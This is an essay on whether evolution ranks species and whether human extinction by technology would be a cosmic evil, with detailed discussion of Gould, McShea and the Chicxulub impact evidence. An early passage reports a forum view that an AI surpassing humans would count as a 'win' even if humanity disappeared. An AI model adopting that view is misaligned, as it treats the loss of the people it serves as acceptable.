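# Whether Humans Are Special in Evolution, and Whether Extinction by Our Own Technology Would Be a Cosmic Evil

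## The argument and its terms

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. In a 1796 lecture about mastodons, the anatomist Georges Cuvier became the first to propose that a species could go extinct, according to *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*. Biologists now think that most species that ever lived are extinct. Humans could die out through a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption, or through their own technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or artificial intelligence. Philosophers disagree about how bad that would be, and about whether it would be bad for anyone or anything besides humans. Some people argue from the history of life that it would be a disaster only for humans, since species come and go and nobody thinks the extinction of the dinosaurs wronged the universe.

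A fable in Daniel Quinn's 1992 novel *Ishmael* illustrates the mood behind this answer. Ishmael, a gorilla, asks his student Alan to tape-record his culture's story of how the world came to be. Alan gives roughly the textbook account: the Big Bang, the sun, the Earth, microbes, fish, reptiles, mammals, primates, "and finally man appeared". He swears that nothing in it is mythical. Ishmael answers with a story about an anthropologist who wanders the Earth half a billion years ago, before anything lived on land, looking for someone to interview. He finds a squishy creature in the shallows, which also swears that its people are strictly rational and have no myths. The creature describes the birth of the universe, the long ages of microorganisms, and the slimes, algae and polyps, then proudly presents the arrival of jellyfish as the climax.

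Ishmael accepts Alan's facts, including that humans evolved, but he calls their arrangement mythical because everything leads up to the teller and then stops. In a passage that readers have copied into Goodreads' *Ishmael Quotes*, the arrival of man "caused no more stir than the appearance of jellyfish".

Quinn's target was the belief that the world exists for humans, who may therefore do as they like with it. One reader applied the fable to human extinction in a post on an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money). The reader grants that humans are at the top for now, but suggests that they may be only a stage in evolution, as the jellyfish were. If the Chicxulub asteroid had not struck what is now Mexico and ended the non-avian dinosaurs, the reader argues, dinosaurs might still be the highest form of consciousness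 that Earth had produced. An AI that humans build, or another species, may likewise rise above humans one day, and people who try very hard to preserve humanity might be standing in its way. The reader does not recommend hastening this, but would count it as a win if humans disappeared and a higher form of sentience carried on.

That post still relies on a ranking in which jellyfish are low, humans are higher, and something else may be higher yet. A more thorough version of the idea drops the ranking, and this is the version that could become a proper argument.

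### The four premises

- Premise 1. Evolution gives no species a higher rank than any other.
- Premise 2. The end-Cretaceous extinction was not a cosmic evil.
- Premise 3. A species that evolution does not rank higher has no greater worth from the cosmic standpoint.
- Premise 4. Apart from which species dies, human extinction by human-made technology would not differ from the end-Cretaceous extinction in any way that matters from the cosmic standpoint.
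- Conclusion. Human extinction by human-made technology would be bad for humans but not a cosmic evil.

The end-Cretaceous extinction wiped out the non-avian dinosaurs and a great many other species. The cosmic standpoint is, roughly, the point of view of someone who takes everything of value into account impartially. A cosmic evil is something bad enough to matter from that standpoint, and not only to those it harms.

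If the premises are true, the part of the conclusion about cosmic evil follows. By Premise 1, evolution does not rank humans above the species that died out at the end of the Cretaceous. By Premise 3, humans therefore have no greater worth than those species had from the cosmic standpoint. Premise 4 rules out any other relevant difference between human extinction and the end-Cretaceous extinction, so human extinction would be no worse from that standpoint. By Premise 2, the end-Cretaceous extinction was not a cosmic evil, so human extinction, being no worse, would not be one either.

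A little notation makes it easier to see where each premise does its work. Let *w* be the worth of whatever dies in an extinction and *c* everything else about the event: its cause, what it prevents, what comes afterwards. Let *f(w, c)* be how bad the extinction is from the cosmic standpoint, and let *t* be the level of badness at which something becomes a cosmic evil. Write *H* for human extinction by human-made technology and *K* for the end-Cretaceous extinction. Then

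$$f(w_H, c_H) = f(w_H, c_K) \le f(w_K, c_K) < t$$

The equals sign follows from Premise 4, under which swapping the circumstances of one event for those of the other changes nothing if the worth of the victims stays fixed. The middle step follows from Premises 1 and 3, which together imply that *w* for humans is no greater than *w* for what died in the Cretaceous. (Many species died then, so if worth adds up across species, more worth was lost than this step requires.) The last step is Premise 2. The derivation also needs an unstated assumption, that it matters *which* species dies only because of what that species is worth, and that losing more worth never makes an extinction less bad. This seems a fair reading of what the argument's defenders mean.

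The first half of the conclusion, that extinction would be bad for humans, is common ground and does not come from the premises. Hardly anyone on either side denies that it is bad for people to die before their time.

A critic who thinks that human extinction would be a cosmic evil has to reject at least one premise. Someone who sees evolution as a climb toward intelligence, with humans at the top, rejects Premise 1. Someone who thinks that the ability to reason gives humans a special worth, whatever evolution favours, can accept Premise 1 and reject Premise 3. Objections about the future generations who would never live, or about the guilt of whoever built the machine that caused the extinction, challenge Premise 4. Less commonly, a critic might reject Premise 2 and say that the end of the dinosaurs was itself a calamity on the largest scale.

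Rejecting a premise removes this argument's support for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, an earlier essay on the website 3 Quarks Daily, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the dinosaurs. It starts from Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who held that death is nothing to fear because nobody is around to experience being dead. The essayist adds that a species is only a taxonomic unit, with no projects of its own and no interest in continuing. The essay also goes further, concluding that because the end of humanity won't matter from the perspective of the universe, it shouldn't matter to people now. The four-premise argument doesn't take that last step, so someone can accept all of it and still care about human survival more than about anything else.

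### Species, lineages and mass extinctions

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of a species, by the count in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, but the standard view among those who classify organisms is that species are primarily lineages. Wilson, in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, defines a lineage as a sequence of reproducing entities, the simplest example being a line of parents and offspring. On this view, an organism belongs to a species because of its place in a line of descent, whatever its traits. A child who will never be able to reason is therefore as human as anyone else, while a creature on a distant planet that looked and thought exactly like a human but shared no ancestors with us would not be human. A mass extinction is the loss of a great many species in a geologically short time; *Causes of global extinctions in the history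 of life* puts the threshold at about three quarters of existing biodiversity. Paleontologists usually list five in the last 500 million years or so, the "Big Five", of which the most recent is the end-Cretaceous extinction, some 66 million years ago. David Raup and Jack Sepkoski drew up the list from marine fossils about forty years ago. As *Forty years later* explains, later work found that the five do not stand out statistically from the background of extinction, although they remain the largest events since the early Ordovician, more than 400 million years ago. One researcher has counted as many as 64 candidate events, according to *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*.

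The argument does not depend on the exact cut-off. The extinction of humans alone would remove only one species, so it would not be a mass extinction by any of these measures.

The lineage view does show, however, that "extinction" has two meanings. A species can end because its members die and leave no descendants, or because its descendants change so much over many generations that biologists would give them a new name. The second kind doesn't require anyone to die early. The four premises concern the first kind.

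### Two standpoints and two kinds of evil

Premises 1 and 3 move between two ways of looking at living things, and the shift is easy to miss. To take the evolutionary standpoint is to describe living things by their descent, spread, persistence and extinction, without judging their worth. A biologist who keeps to it can report that one lineage reached every continent while another died out. If she adds that the second outcome was a pity, she has left the evolutionary standpoint.

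The cosmic standpoint is the impartial view of what things are worth, taking into account everything of value, everywhere and at all times. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, describes it as a view of everywhere and expressly denies that it is the cosmos's own perspective. Premise 3 connects the two standpoints by moving from a fact about what evolution does to a claim about what things are worth.

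The word "evil" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, any bad state of affairs or wrongful act is an evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) gives a toothache and a harmless lie as examples. In the narrow sense, only the most despicable acts and characters are evil, and only moral agents can be evil. The argument depends on the broad sense. An asteroid is not a moral agent, so in the narrow sense Premise 2 would be true by definition, and comparing the dinosaurs' extinction with anything humans do would be pointless. "Cosmic evil" therefore means something very bad on the largest scale, whether or not a moral agent is responsible.

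Broad evil is either natural or moral, depending on its origin. Natural evil is harm that no agent is to blame for, and moral evil is harm that comes from culpable action or neglect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* gives the example of a coachman who learns that he has terminal cancer and then beats his horse without mercy. The cancer is a natural evil, and the horse's suffering is a moral one. One might object that the coachman is also part of nature, and that natural causes explain his temper as well as his cancer. Philosophers called compatibilists accept this and still hold that he chose freely, in which case his cruelty has both a natural and a moral origin. Human technology is likewise a product of nature in the sense that humans are, but this does not settle whether anyone is to blame for what it does.

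### Bad for someone, bad impartially, and wrong

People who argue about extinction often treat three different judgements as one. A small example helps to separate them.

A family of four lives in a house at the foot of a hill. In one version, a week of rain loosens the slope and a landslide buries the house. In the other, a man with a grudge against the father sets the house on fire. All four die either way, and we can suppose they suffer equally.

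Both events are bad *for someone*, and an event can be bad in this way only if it has a victim. The victims here are the parents and children, who lose the years they would have had, and the grandmother who outlives them.

Both events are also bad *impartially*. A stranger who gives everyone's good the same weight still has reason to wish that the family had lived. This judgement can differ from the first. Suppose that the landslide was heading for a village of two hundred people, and an outcrop of rock turned it onto the house instead. This is just as bad for the family as before, but impartially it is better than the landslide hitting the village.

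Only the arson is *wrong*, because wrongness is a judgement about what an agent did, and in the landslide nobody did anything. If a county engineer had known that the slope was failing and had filed the report away, the engineer would have acted wrongly, and the deaths would no longer be a purely natural evil. An act can be wrong even when it causes no harm. If the man's match goes out in the rain and the family never finds out, he has still done something terrible.

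People's intuitions differ about whether the fire is also a worse *event* than the landslide when the same four people die in each. Anyone who defends Premise 4 is committed to an answer in the case of extinction.

Calling something a cosmic evil is a judgement of the second kind. It means that the harm is impartially bad and large enough to matter even when compared with everything else of value, in all places and at all times. The family's deaths are impartially bad in both versions, but few people would call them a cosmic evil, because the harm is not that large. The argument's conclusion is that extinction would be bad for humans, which is a judgement of the first kind, but would not be a cosmic evil. This includes no judgement of the third kind, so a person could accept every premise and still believe that the people who built the machine that ended humanity had committed the worst crime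 in history.

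## Whether evolution ranks species

Premise 1 contradicts the ladder of nature, an old and respectable idea. From Aristotle until well into the eighteenth century, European scholars ranked living things on this ladder, with plants near the bottom, then worms and shellfish, fish, birds, four-footed beasts and finally humans. Christian writers put angels above humans. Each kind of thing had one rung, and those on higher rungs were considered better.

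The only illustration in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) is a branching tree. On this tree, a jellyfish is a very distant cousin of humans, rather than a stage on the way to them as it would be on a ladder. The last common ancestor of humans and jellyfish was neither a human nor a jellyfish, and both lines have been evolving for the same number of years since. Because all known life shares a common ancestor, the lines leading to all living species have had equally long to evolve, though some have changed much less in shape than others. A bacterium in the human gut has an ancestry of more than three billion years, as long as its host's, but with vastly more generations because bacteria divide so quickly.

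People can easily turn the evolutionary tree into a ladder by accident if they trace one path and leave out the other branches. Gregory (2008) explains in *Evolutionary Trends* that museums and textbooks did this with horses, showing a neat line from a small ancestor with several toes to the large, single-toed modern horse. Fossils show that horses weighed between about 10 and 50 kilograms from 55 to 20 million years ago, after which some lines grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. Only one genus is left, and if it had been the dwarfed *Nannippus*, hardly anyone would have noticed a trend towards larger size.

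In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould objects to the usual procession from microbe to human through a jellyfish, a trilobite, a fish, an amphibian, a dinosaur and a mammal. These creatures, he writes, are distantly related, not a series of ancestors and descendants. Darwin himself never entirely gave up the idea of evolutionary progress. He closes the *Origin* by predicting "progress towards perfection", a phrase Gould attributes to Victorian taste. According to *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins* (Shanahan, 1999), biologists have disagreed about progress ever since.

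The evolutionary tree shows that living species are not stages of one another, but it doesn't rule out an overall direction to evolution. The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, and someone who ranks species could argue that evolution has been moving in a direction and that humans have gone furthest.

### A random walk beside a wall

Gould answered this in his 1996 book *Full House*. He accepted that the most complex species of each age may tend to be more complex than those before, but argued that this trend could occur without anything driving it. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) contrasts his acceptance of the trend with his earlier refusal to grant that complexity had tended to grow at all.

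Life began about as simple as chemistry and physics allow a living thing to be. Gould calls this limit the left wall, and bacteria have stayed beside it ever since. A lineage at the wall can become more complex but not simpler, so as life diversifies, its average and maximum complexity rise. This happens even if lineages away from the wall are no more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. Gould compares the process to a drunk staggering between the wall of a bar and the gutter. He ends up in the gutter without heading for it, because the wall keeps turning him back on the other side.

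A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that 64 lineages start at complexity 0, beside the wall. At every step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and half move down one, except that the half that would move down from 0 stay there. After one step, 32 lineages are at 0 and 32 are at 1. The table shows how many are at each level after that.

| Step | Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
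|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | – | – | – | – | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | – | – | 1.19 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.53 |

Level 0 remains the most common throughout, although someone who looked only at the record-holders would see 0, 2, 4 and 6 and infer a steady climb. Lineages away from the wall have no upward tendency. Of the four that reach level 4 after four steps, one is at level 6 two steps later, two are back at level 4, and one is at level 2. The average still rises roughly with the square root of time, from about 7.5 after 100 steps to about 15.5 after 400.

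This toy model keeps the number of lineages fixed, so the group at the wall shrinks. In Gould's picture, by contrast, the bacterial peak grows taller without moving. If lineages could split in two, the number at the wall would grow as well, even though no lineage would tend to move upward.

"Random" changes in this sense still have causes. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, recounts how Gould, David Raup and two colleagues simulated random speciation and extinction in 1973 and obtained family trees much like real ones. They assumed that natural selection operates in every generation, but let its direction vary over longer periods. A parasite that loses organs it no longer needs is adapting just as much as a host that acquires new defences.

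Gould offers some evidence that the history of life resembles the drunkard's walk. Life stayed almost entirely single-celled for the first five sixths of its recorded history, which would be surprising if complexity were a great advantage. He also cites two studies of groups that began far enough from the wall to move either way, one of mammalian vertebrae and one of the wavy seams in ammonite shells. Neither found a tendency towards complexity, but two studies are too few to support a claim about all of life, as Gould himself acknowledged.

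### The case for a direction

In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of *Full House*, the biologist Richard Dawkins objected that Gould had tied progress to complexity, which made progress too easy to deny. Natural selection is cumulative because each generation starts from what earlier selection has kept. An eye that can tell light from dark may acquire a cup, later a lens, and later muscles that focus the lens. Over millions of years, a lineage gathers more parts that work together for its way of life. Enemies speed this up. Crabs evolve stronger claws, snails evolve thicker shells, and the crabs' claws grow stronger again. Gould accepts this example, which comes from the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij.

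Dawkins seems right that this is a real direction, at least while an arms race lasts. But it can't be used to rank species against each other, because every lineage improves at something different. Philosophy Now's *Evolution or Progress* notes that an octopus would gain nothing from feathered wings, nor an albatross from clever tentacles. Another ten million years of cumulative selection might produce a better octopus and a better albatross, but we still couldn't say which was ahead.

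John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed something closer to a ladder in 1995. They described several major transitions, or changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The complex cell with a nucleus, for example, most likely arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe, and neither partner's descendants can now live alone. Later transitions led to many-celled bodies, insect colonies and human societies with language. Each builds on earlier ones (an ant colony needs ants, and an ant needs complex cells), so the order is not accidental, and humans come last.

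The eighth and last transition on the original list, *Primate societies to human societies*, has the weakest claim to be there. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the criticism that it fails the test of free-living units merging into a larger individual. People who speak a language can still have children without their society reproducing as a unit. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* attributes the problem to the list mixing two kinds of entry. Some, like language and the genetic code, are included because they introduced a new way of passing on information, and others because they created a new kind of individual.

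Daniel McShea, the paleobiologist who did the vertebrae study, has often seen people slip between these two standards. In an example from his *Evolutionary Success* (2023), someone defines complexity as the number of levels of parts within wholes, shows that it has increased over the history of life, and then claims that humans represent a new level because they have language. Language may make us complex in some sense, but it has no obvious connection to the original measure.

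Even a flawless list of evolutionary transitions would not show that later organisms had superseded earlier ones. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that simpler organisms persist alongside more complex ones. Bacteria, for example, have never become multicellular animals and are not progressing toward becoming them.

McShea also gave biologists a way to test for direction instead of arguing about it. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to move the same way. In a passive trend they move in various ways, and the average shifts for some other reason, such as a wall. Gregory describes three tests:

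- Look at the minimum. If the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest, the trend is probably driven. If they stay put, it is probably passive.
- Look at a subgroup well away from the wall. In a passive trend its members should spread out evenly on both sides, as the lineages at level 4 did. In a driven trend the subgroup should be lopsided in the same way as the whole.
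- Compare ancestors with their descendants. This is the most powerful test, but paleontologists can rarely identify a true ancestor in the fossil record and have to make do with earlier and later relatives.

If each lineage in the toy walk went up three times out of four, the average after 100 steps would be about 50 instead of 7.5, and almost no lineages would remain at the wall. In real life the wall is crowded, which fits a passive trend for life as a whole, but there could still be driven trends within particular groups. In many species, for instance, larger individuals survive and reproduce better than smaller ones, which could push a whole group towards greater size. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) showed how to divide a single trend into driven and passive portions, and applied the method to the size of fossil rodents. Mix thinks McShea's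 terms lead too quickly to claims about causes, since even a clear directional trend is evidence that selection occurred but doesn't measure how strong it was.

McShea has since given a reason to doubt that Gould's random walk is unbiased. He and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that complexity, in the sense of how different an organism's parts are from one another, increases by default, because similar parts accumulate different chance changes and become less alike unless selection prevents it. If they are right, the walk tends towards greater complexity even far from the wall. But this complexity is only differentiation among parts, which arises without selection favouring it, and the tendency gives no reason to expect intelligence.

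Whether a trend is driven or passive also affects what to expect for humans. McShea, quoted by Gregory, argues that the common assumption that primate intelligence will keep rising in humans is justified only if forces act on most primate lineages across the whole range of intelligence. If they act only at the low end, a species at the high end, like ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain more.

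The London Review of Books essay *On the Darwinian View of Progress* separates the Darwinian case for progress into three parts: an account of how evolution works, an idea of what progress is, and evidence that evolution, working that way, produces progress. If someone found a driven trend towards intelligence across the whole of life, it would help with the first and third parts, but a person would still have to decide that more intelligence counts as progress when thicker shells do not.

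### Five lineages, four measures

Someone who believes evolution ranks species might drop the claim that evolution has a direction and ask which species have been most successful. Desmond and Ramsey (2023) observe in *Introduction* that popular writers call humans an "evolutionary success story". But success can be measured in several ways, and the rankings differ. The table ranks humans against four other groups.

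| Lineage | Persistence (years) | Biomass (gigatons of carbon) | Described species | Effect on the planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 1st (2.7–3.5 billion) | 2nd (a few tenths) | 3rd (a few thousand) | 1st |
| Horseshoe crabs | 2nd (over 450 million) | 5th (negligible) | 4th (4) | 5th |
| Beetles | 3rd (about 300 million) | 3rd or 4th (under 0.2) | 1st (about 400,000) | 4th |
| Grasses | 4th (about 100 million) | 1st (over 1) | 2nd (about 12,000) | 3rd |
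| Humans | 5th (300,000) | 3rd or 4th (0.06) | 5th (1) | 2nd |

The ages of cyanobacteria, horseshoe crabs and humans come from Klotz, in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), and the number of horseshoe crab species comes from Buskell, in *Human Success*. The other ages and species counts are round textbook figures.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), the best guide to biomass, estimates that all living things contain about 550 gigatons of carbon. Humans account for 0.06 gigatons and all land arthropods together for 0.2 gigatons. Beetles can't exceed the arthropod total, but whether they outweigh humans remains unclear. Crops contain about 10 gigatons, and since wheat, rice, maize and sugar cane are all grasses, grasses must far outweigh humans even without counting the prairies. The figure for cyanobacteria is only a rough estimate.

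The last column is a judgement, because there is no common unit for effects on a planet. Cyanobacteria put the oxygen into the atmosphere, which made animal life possible, but *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* also describes this as a catastrophe that caused a mass extinction. Human effects have been smaller but much faster. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that total plant biomass has roughly halved since civilisation began, and that wild mammal biomass has fallen by about five sixths since before humans began wiping out large animals. Total mammal biomass has quadrupled over the same period, and nearly all of the gain is people and their livestock. Humans would probably rank first if the measure were change per century.

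Humans rank second by effect and last by persistence, and the reverse is true of horseshoe crabs. The table also puts humans at a disadvantage by comparing one species with groups of thousands. Humans have a large biomass for a single species. Bar-On and colleagues find that one species of Antarctic krill contributes about 0.05 gigatons, close to the human figure, and that all the world's termite species together weigh about the same. Humans outweigh all wild mammals combined by more than eight to one. Klotz concludes from the biomass figures that general intelligence is one of the least successful strategies in the history of life, but he compares humans with all plants and all bacteria.

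### Whether persistence is neutral

Klotz gives biomass a minor role and mainly argues that persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts before it goes extinct, is a neutral way to compare species. When people ask which species is the most successful, they tend to think of technology, culture and control of the environment. General intelligence produces all of these, so judging species by them favors the generally intelligent one. Persistence avoids this circularity, in Klotz's view, because it applies to every lineage whatever its mental powers, and because an extinct species can't achieve anything else.

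By this measure general intelligence has little to show so far. The longest-lasting lineages have none, and Klotz finds no sign that it helped anything through a mass extinction. He cites research in which larger-brained birds die less often, and other research in which larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. A trait can therefore be good for individuals and bad for the lineage. Klotz adds that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the very species that has it, through nuclear war, engineered diseases and the like. (His target is the assumption, common among people trying to build artificial general intelligence, that such intelligence is obviously valuable.)

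Klotz calls it premature to draw conclusions from 300,000 years of human existence, about one fifteen-hundredth of the time horseshoe crabs have existed. Another 100 million years of humans would only begin to count as evidence for intelligence, while extinction within the next few thousand would count clearly against it. He also concedes survivorship bias, since the ancient lineages on his list are the ones that happened to last. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, estimated that at least 99.9 percent of all species have gone extinct. Almost none of those species had general intelligence, if only because so few species ever have.

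A deeper problem is that Klotz's comparison in large part rewards staying the same, which is an odd standard to call neutral. No living species of horseshoe crab is 450 million years old. That is the age of the group, whose members have kept much the same body all that time. Humans also belong to older groups. Primates go back tens of millions of years and mammals more than 200 million, and all living things have equally old lineages if traced back far enough. Horseshoe crabs come out ahead because their ancestors looked enough like them for biologists to use the same name.

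The fact that every other achievement depends on survival doesn't justify ranking species by it either. A composer has to be alive to write music, but nobody ranks composers by their age at death. Klotz ends with a cheetah that, if it could reason about evolution, might consider speed the most valuable trait a species can have. Similarly, a horseshoe crab that could reason would presumably choose persistence.

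Klotz half admits this when he says that the choice among measures is not free of values. McShea argues more generally that "success" always implies a standard, and that nature offers none that we could know of. Even if we discovered that nature valued complexity, we could logically still value simplicity. He allows a metaphorical sense in which nature "values" whatever evolution tends to promote, but evolution promotes several things, including fitness, diversity and complexity, and these can conflict. McShea asks whether a complex species that is prone to extinction because of its complexity would be a success, and the metaphor doesn't settle this. He also imagines a species that keeps expanding by destroying its competitors and using up its surroundings. Even if it found a way to survive, many people would hesitate to call it successful, for reasons that don't come from biology.

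Premise 1 therefore looks true. People could order species by many facts that evolution produces, but nothing in evolution makes one of those orders the correct ranking. Anyone who calls humans the summit of evolution is using a standard from outside evolution, and so is a misanthrope who calls them a brief and botched experiment.

Humans can still be special in the sense of being unusual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* locates human uniqueness in language, cognition and the passing on of culture, rather than in great genetic distance from other species. Human culture is also cumulative. People inherit what earlier generations worked out, add to it and pass it on, so a schoolchild can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries. Klotz thinks this may be our most distinctive feature, and that it could undermine his own comparison, since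 a species that can teach its young about the dangers it has created might avoid them, though it can also teach them to build more dangerous things. Cyanobacteria were also unusual when they began filling the air with oxygen, but neither that nor human culture gives a species a rank in evolution. Whether culture gives humans greater worth is discussed under Premise 3.

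## What the end-Cretaceous extinction shows

Premise 2 is about the end-Cretaceous extinction, and for a long time nobody knew what caused it. In 1964 the paleontologist Glenn Jepsen listed the causes people had proposed for the end of the dinosaurs, included flying saucers and world-weariness as jokes, and concluded that no one knew. Moynihan tells this story in *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs* as part of a longer history in which scientists and the public mostly assumed that the dinosaurs had failed at something.

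### An asteroid in the clay

The answer came from an attempt to work out how long a layer of clay had taken to settle. Near Gubbio in Italy, a centimetre of clay separates limestone full of Cretaceous plankton shells from limestone in which most of those species have vanished. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues measured the clay's iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Meteorite dust drifts down onto the sea floor, so a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium.

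*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) reported that the boundary clay had about 30 times the usual amount of iridium. None of the 27 other elements they measured increased nearly as much. Two clay seams a little further down had no detectable iridium, so clay doesn't simply collect the metal. At the same boundary, iridium increased about 160-fold in Denmark and about 20-fold in New Zealand.

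The team proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth and used four methods to estimate its diameter, arriving at 10 kilometres, give or take 4. A rough version of one estimate starts with the Danish clay, where a layer one centimetre thick holds about 72 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre. Over the whole surface of the Earth, that would be some 370,000 tonnes. Stony meteorites contain roughly half a gram of iridium per tonne, so the asteroid would have weighed about 730 billion tonnes and measured about 8 kilometres across. Denmark is not a fair sample of the planet, but the diameter grows only with the cube root of the mass, so if the iridium figure were eight times too high, the true diameter would still be half the estimate.

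Geologists later identified a crater 180 to 200 kilometres wide at Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. By 2010 they knew of more than 350 places where the boundary layer survives. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues showed in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2010) that the debris in this layer thins steadily with distance from the crater. The deposits are between one metre and more than 80 metres thick around Central America, a few centimetres thick between 1,000 and 5,000 kilometres away, and a few millimetres thick beyond that. The debris also matches the rocks under Yucatán, including in the age of its zircon crystals. The team dated the impact to about 65.5 million years ago, but geologists have since settled on 66 million, according to Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025).

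A few researchers accepted the impact but argued that it happened about 300,000 years too early to have caused the extinction. Around the Gulf of Mexico, some of the impact debris lies beneath thick beds of sand. If the sand built up slowly, the debris must be much older than the layer above it that marks the extinction. Schulte and colleagues replied that tsunamis and underwater landslides deposited the sand all at once, too fast for anything to settle and live on the sea floor as it piled up. The sand also contains shallow-water organisms. If they had lived where their shells now lie, sea level would have had to change by more than 500 metres, unrealistically fast.

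### Heat, darkness and hunger

The blast in Mexico killed whatever was near it, and tsunamis swept the surrounding coasts, but debris from the impact killed dinosaurs as far away as Mongolia. Droplets of molten rock rose above the atmosphere, spread around the world and gave off heat as they fell back in. Researchers still dispute how much heat they produced. Schulte and colleagues judged that it would have injured living things for a few minutes but not ignited wood, and they saw no good evidence of large fires except perhaps near the crater.

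A team at Purdue University reopened the question in July 2026. Their simulations include a cloud of very fine dust that kept the heat from escaping into space. According to Nautilus' *Dinosaurs May Have Been Literally Charbroiled After the Asteroid Impact* (2026), animals in the open would have received 17 times the dose of radiant heat that is certain to kill a human. Team member Brandon Johnson says in Popular Science's *Dinosaurs died out within hours, new study suggests* that this might have killed nearly everything within the first hour or two. So far this result comes only from models, and the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Os dinossauros morreram aos poucos ou de uma vez?* notes that most of the physical evidence for fires comes from the Northern Hemisphere.

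There is more agreement about the cold that followed the heat. The asteroid struck sulphur-rich rock in Mexico and released at least 100 to 500 billion tonnes of sulphur. The sulphur formed a haze that could have cooled the surface by up to 10°C for years or decades, while soot and dust blocked more of the light. Another group argued in July 2026 that fine dust, rather than sulphur from the asteroid itself, caused most of the deaths, according to LiFO's *Νέα στοιχεία για τον αστεροειδή που εξαφάνισε τους δεινόσαυρους* (2026). That leaves open how much the sulphur from the rock contributed.

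Without light, plants and plankton stopped growing. Schulte and colleagues trace the effects in the sediments. Plankton with chalky shells nearly disappeared, and the animals that fed on plankton starved. On land, forests died within days to months. In New Zealand, a thin layer full of fungal spores marks the time when the dead plants were rotting in the dark. Above it are spores of ferns, which quickly colonise bare ground. Plant-eating dinosaurs ran out of food, and soon the meat-eaters did too. Animals did better in places such as lakes, because food chains there start from dead matter washed in from elsewhere, and there was suddenly plenty of it.

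Nobody can count the species that died, since most left no fossils. Schulte and colleagues say more than 60 per cent died. The more usual figure is about three quarters, as in Strange Matters' *Consider the Dinosaur*, and Klotz gives 76 per cent.

### The volcanoes in India

The Deccan eruptions were already pouring lava over western India when the asteroid struck. They lasted about a million years, and their main phase began 400,000 to 600,000 years before the impact. Volcanoes also release sulphur and carbon dioxide, so some geologists have blamed the eruptions for the extinction, alone or together with the impact.

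Volcanoes alone are hard to blame for the extinction because they released sulphur too slowly. Schulte and colleagues estimate that the eruptions released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year. At those rates, they would have taken between 200 and 10,000 years to match what the impact released within minutes, but sulphur haze falls out of the air in a few years. The eruptions probably also caused a moderate warming of about 2°C in the last 400,000 years of the Cretaceous.

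The dispute has since narrowed to whether the eruptions had already weakened life before the asteroid hit. Superinteressante's *A extinção dos dinossauros não foi culpa (só) do meteoro* describes research from 2019 and 2020 suggesting that plenty of lava was flowing before the impact, that the impact made it flow faster, and that the carbon released could have affected the climate. It reports no consensus on how much the volcanoes contributed. But Pincelli Hull and colleagues used temperature records and carbon-cycle models to argue in 2020 that a major release of volcanic gas had begun and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction. The case for the asteroid as the main cause looks strong. The dispute hardly matters for Premise 2, because nobody is to blame for an asteroid or a volcano.

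### Which species lived

Klotz associates survival with small bodies, broad diets, burrowing or aquatic habits and a flexible metabolism. He also includes wide geographic range, which he calls the most pervasive factor in mass extinctions, citing the paleontologist David Jablonski. The studies behind such lists covered very different animals, and their findings don't all agree.

In 2012, Nicholas Longrich and colleagues re-examined North American fossils of lizards and snakes from both sides of the boundary and found that 83 per cent of the species had disappeared. The survivors tended to be small and perhaps to have lived over wider areas. The Alvarez team had listed snakes among the groups that the extinction barely affected. In an earlier study of birds from the last stretch of the Cretaceous, Longrich and two co-authors had identified 17 species, seven of them from archaic groups with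 no known fossils from after the impact. Many kinds of bird died out, even though birds as a group survived.

In 2018, Daniel Field and colleagues investigated why some birds survived the extinction. They used the family tree of living birds, and records of which ones live in trees, to infer the habits their ancestors most likely had. The surviving lineages appear to have lived mostly on the ground or otherwise out of the trees, which makes sense if the forests had gone. Jonathan Hughes and colleagues did the same for mammals in 2021 and found a broadly similar pattern. The one likely exception was the branch that includes primates, some of whose members seem to have stayed in the trees throughout. Both studies infer ancestors' habits from living descendants, so they can't directly compare the lineages that survived with those that died out and left no descendants.

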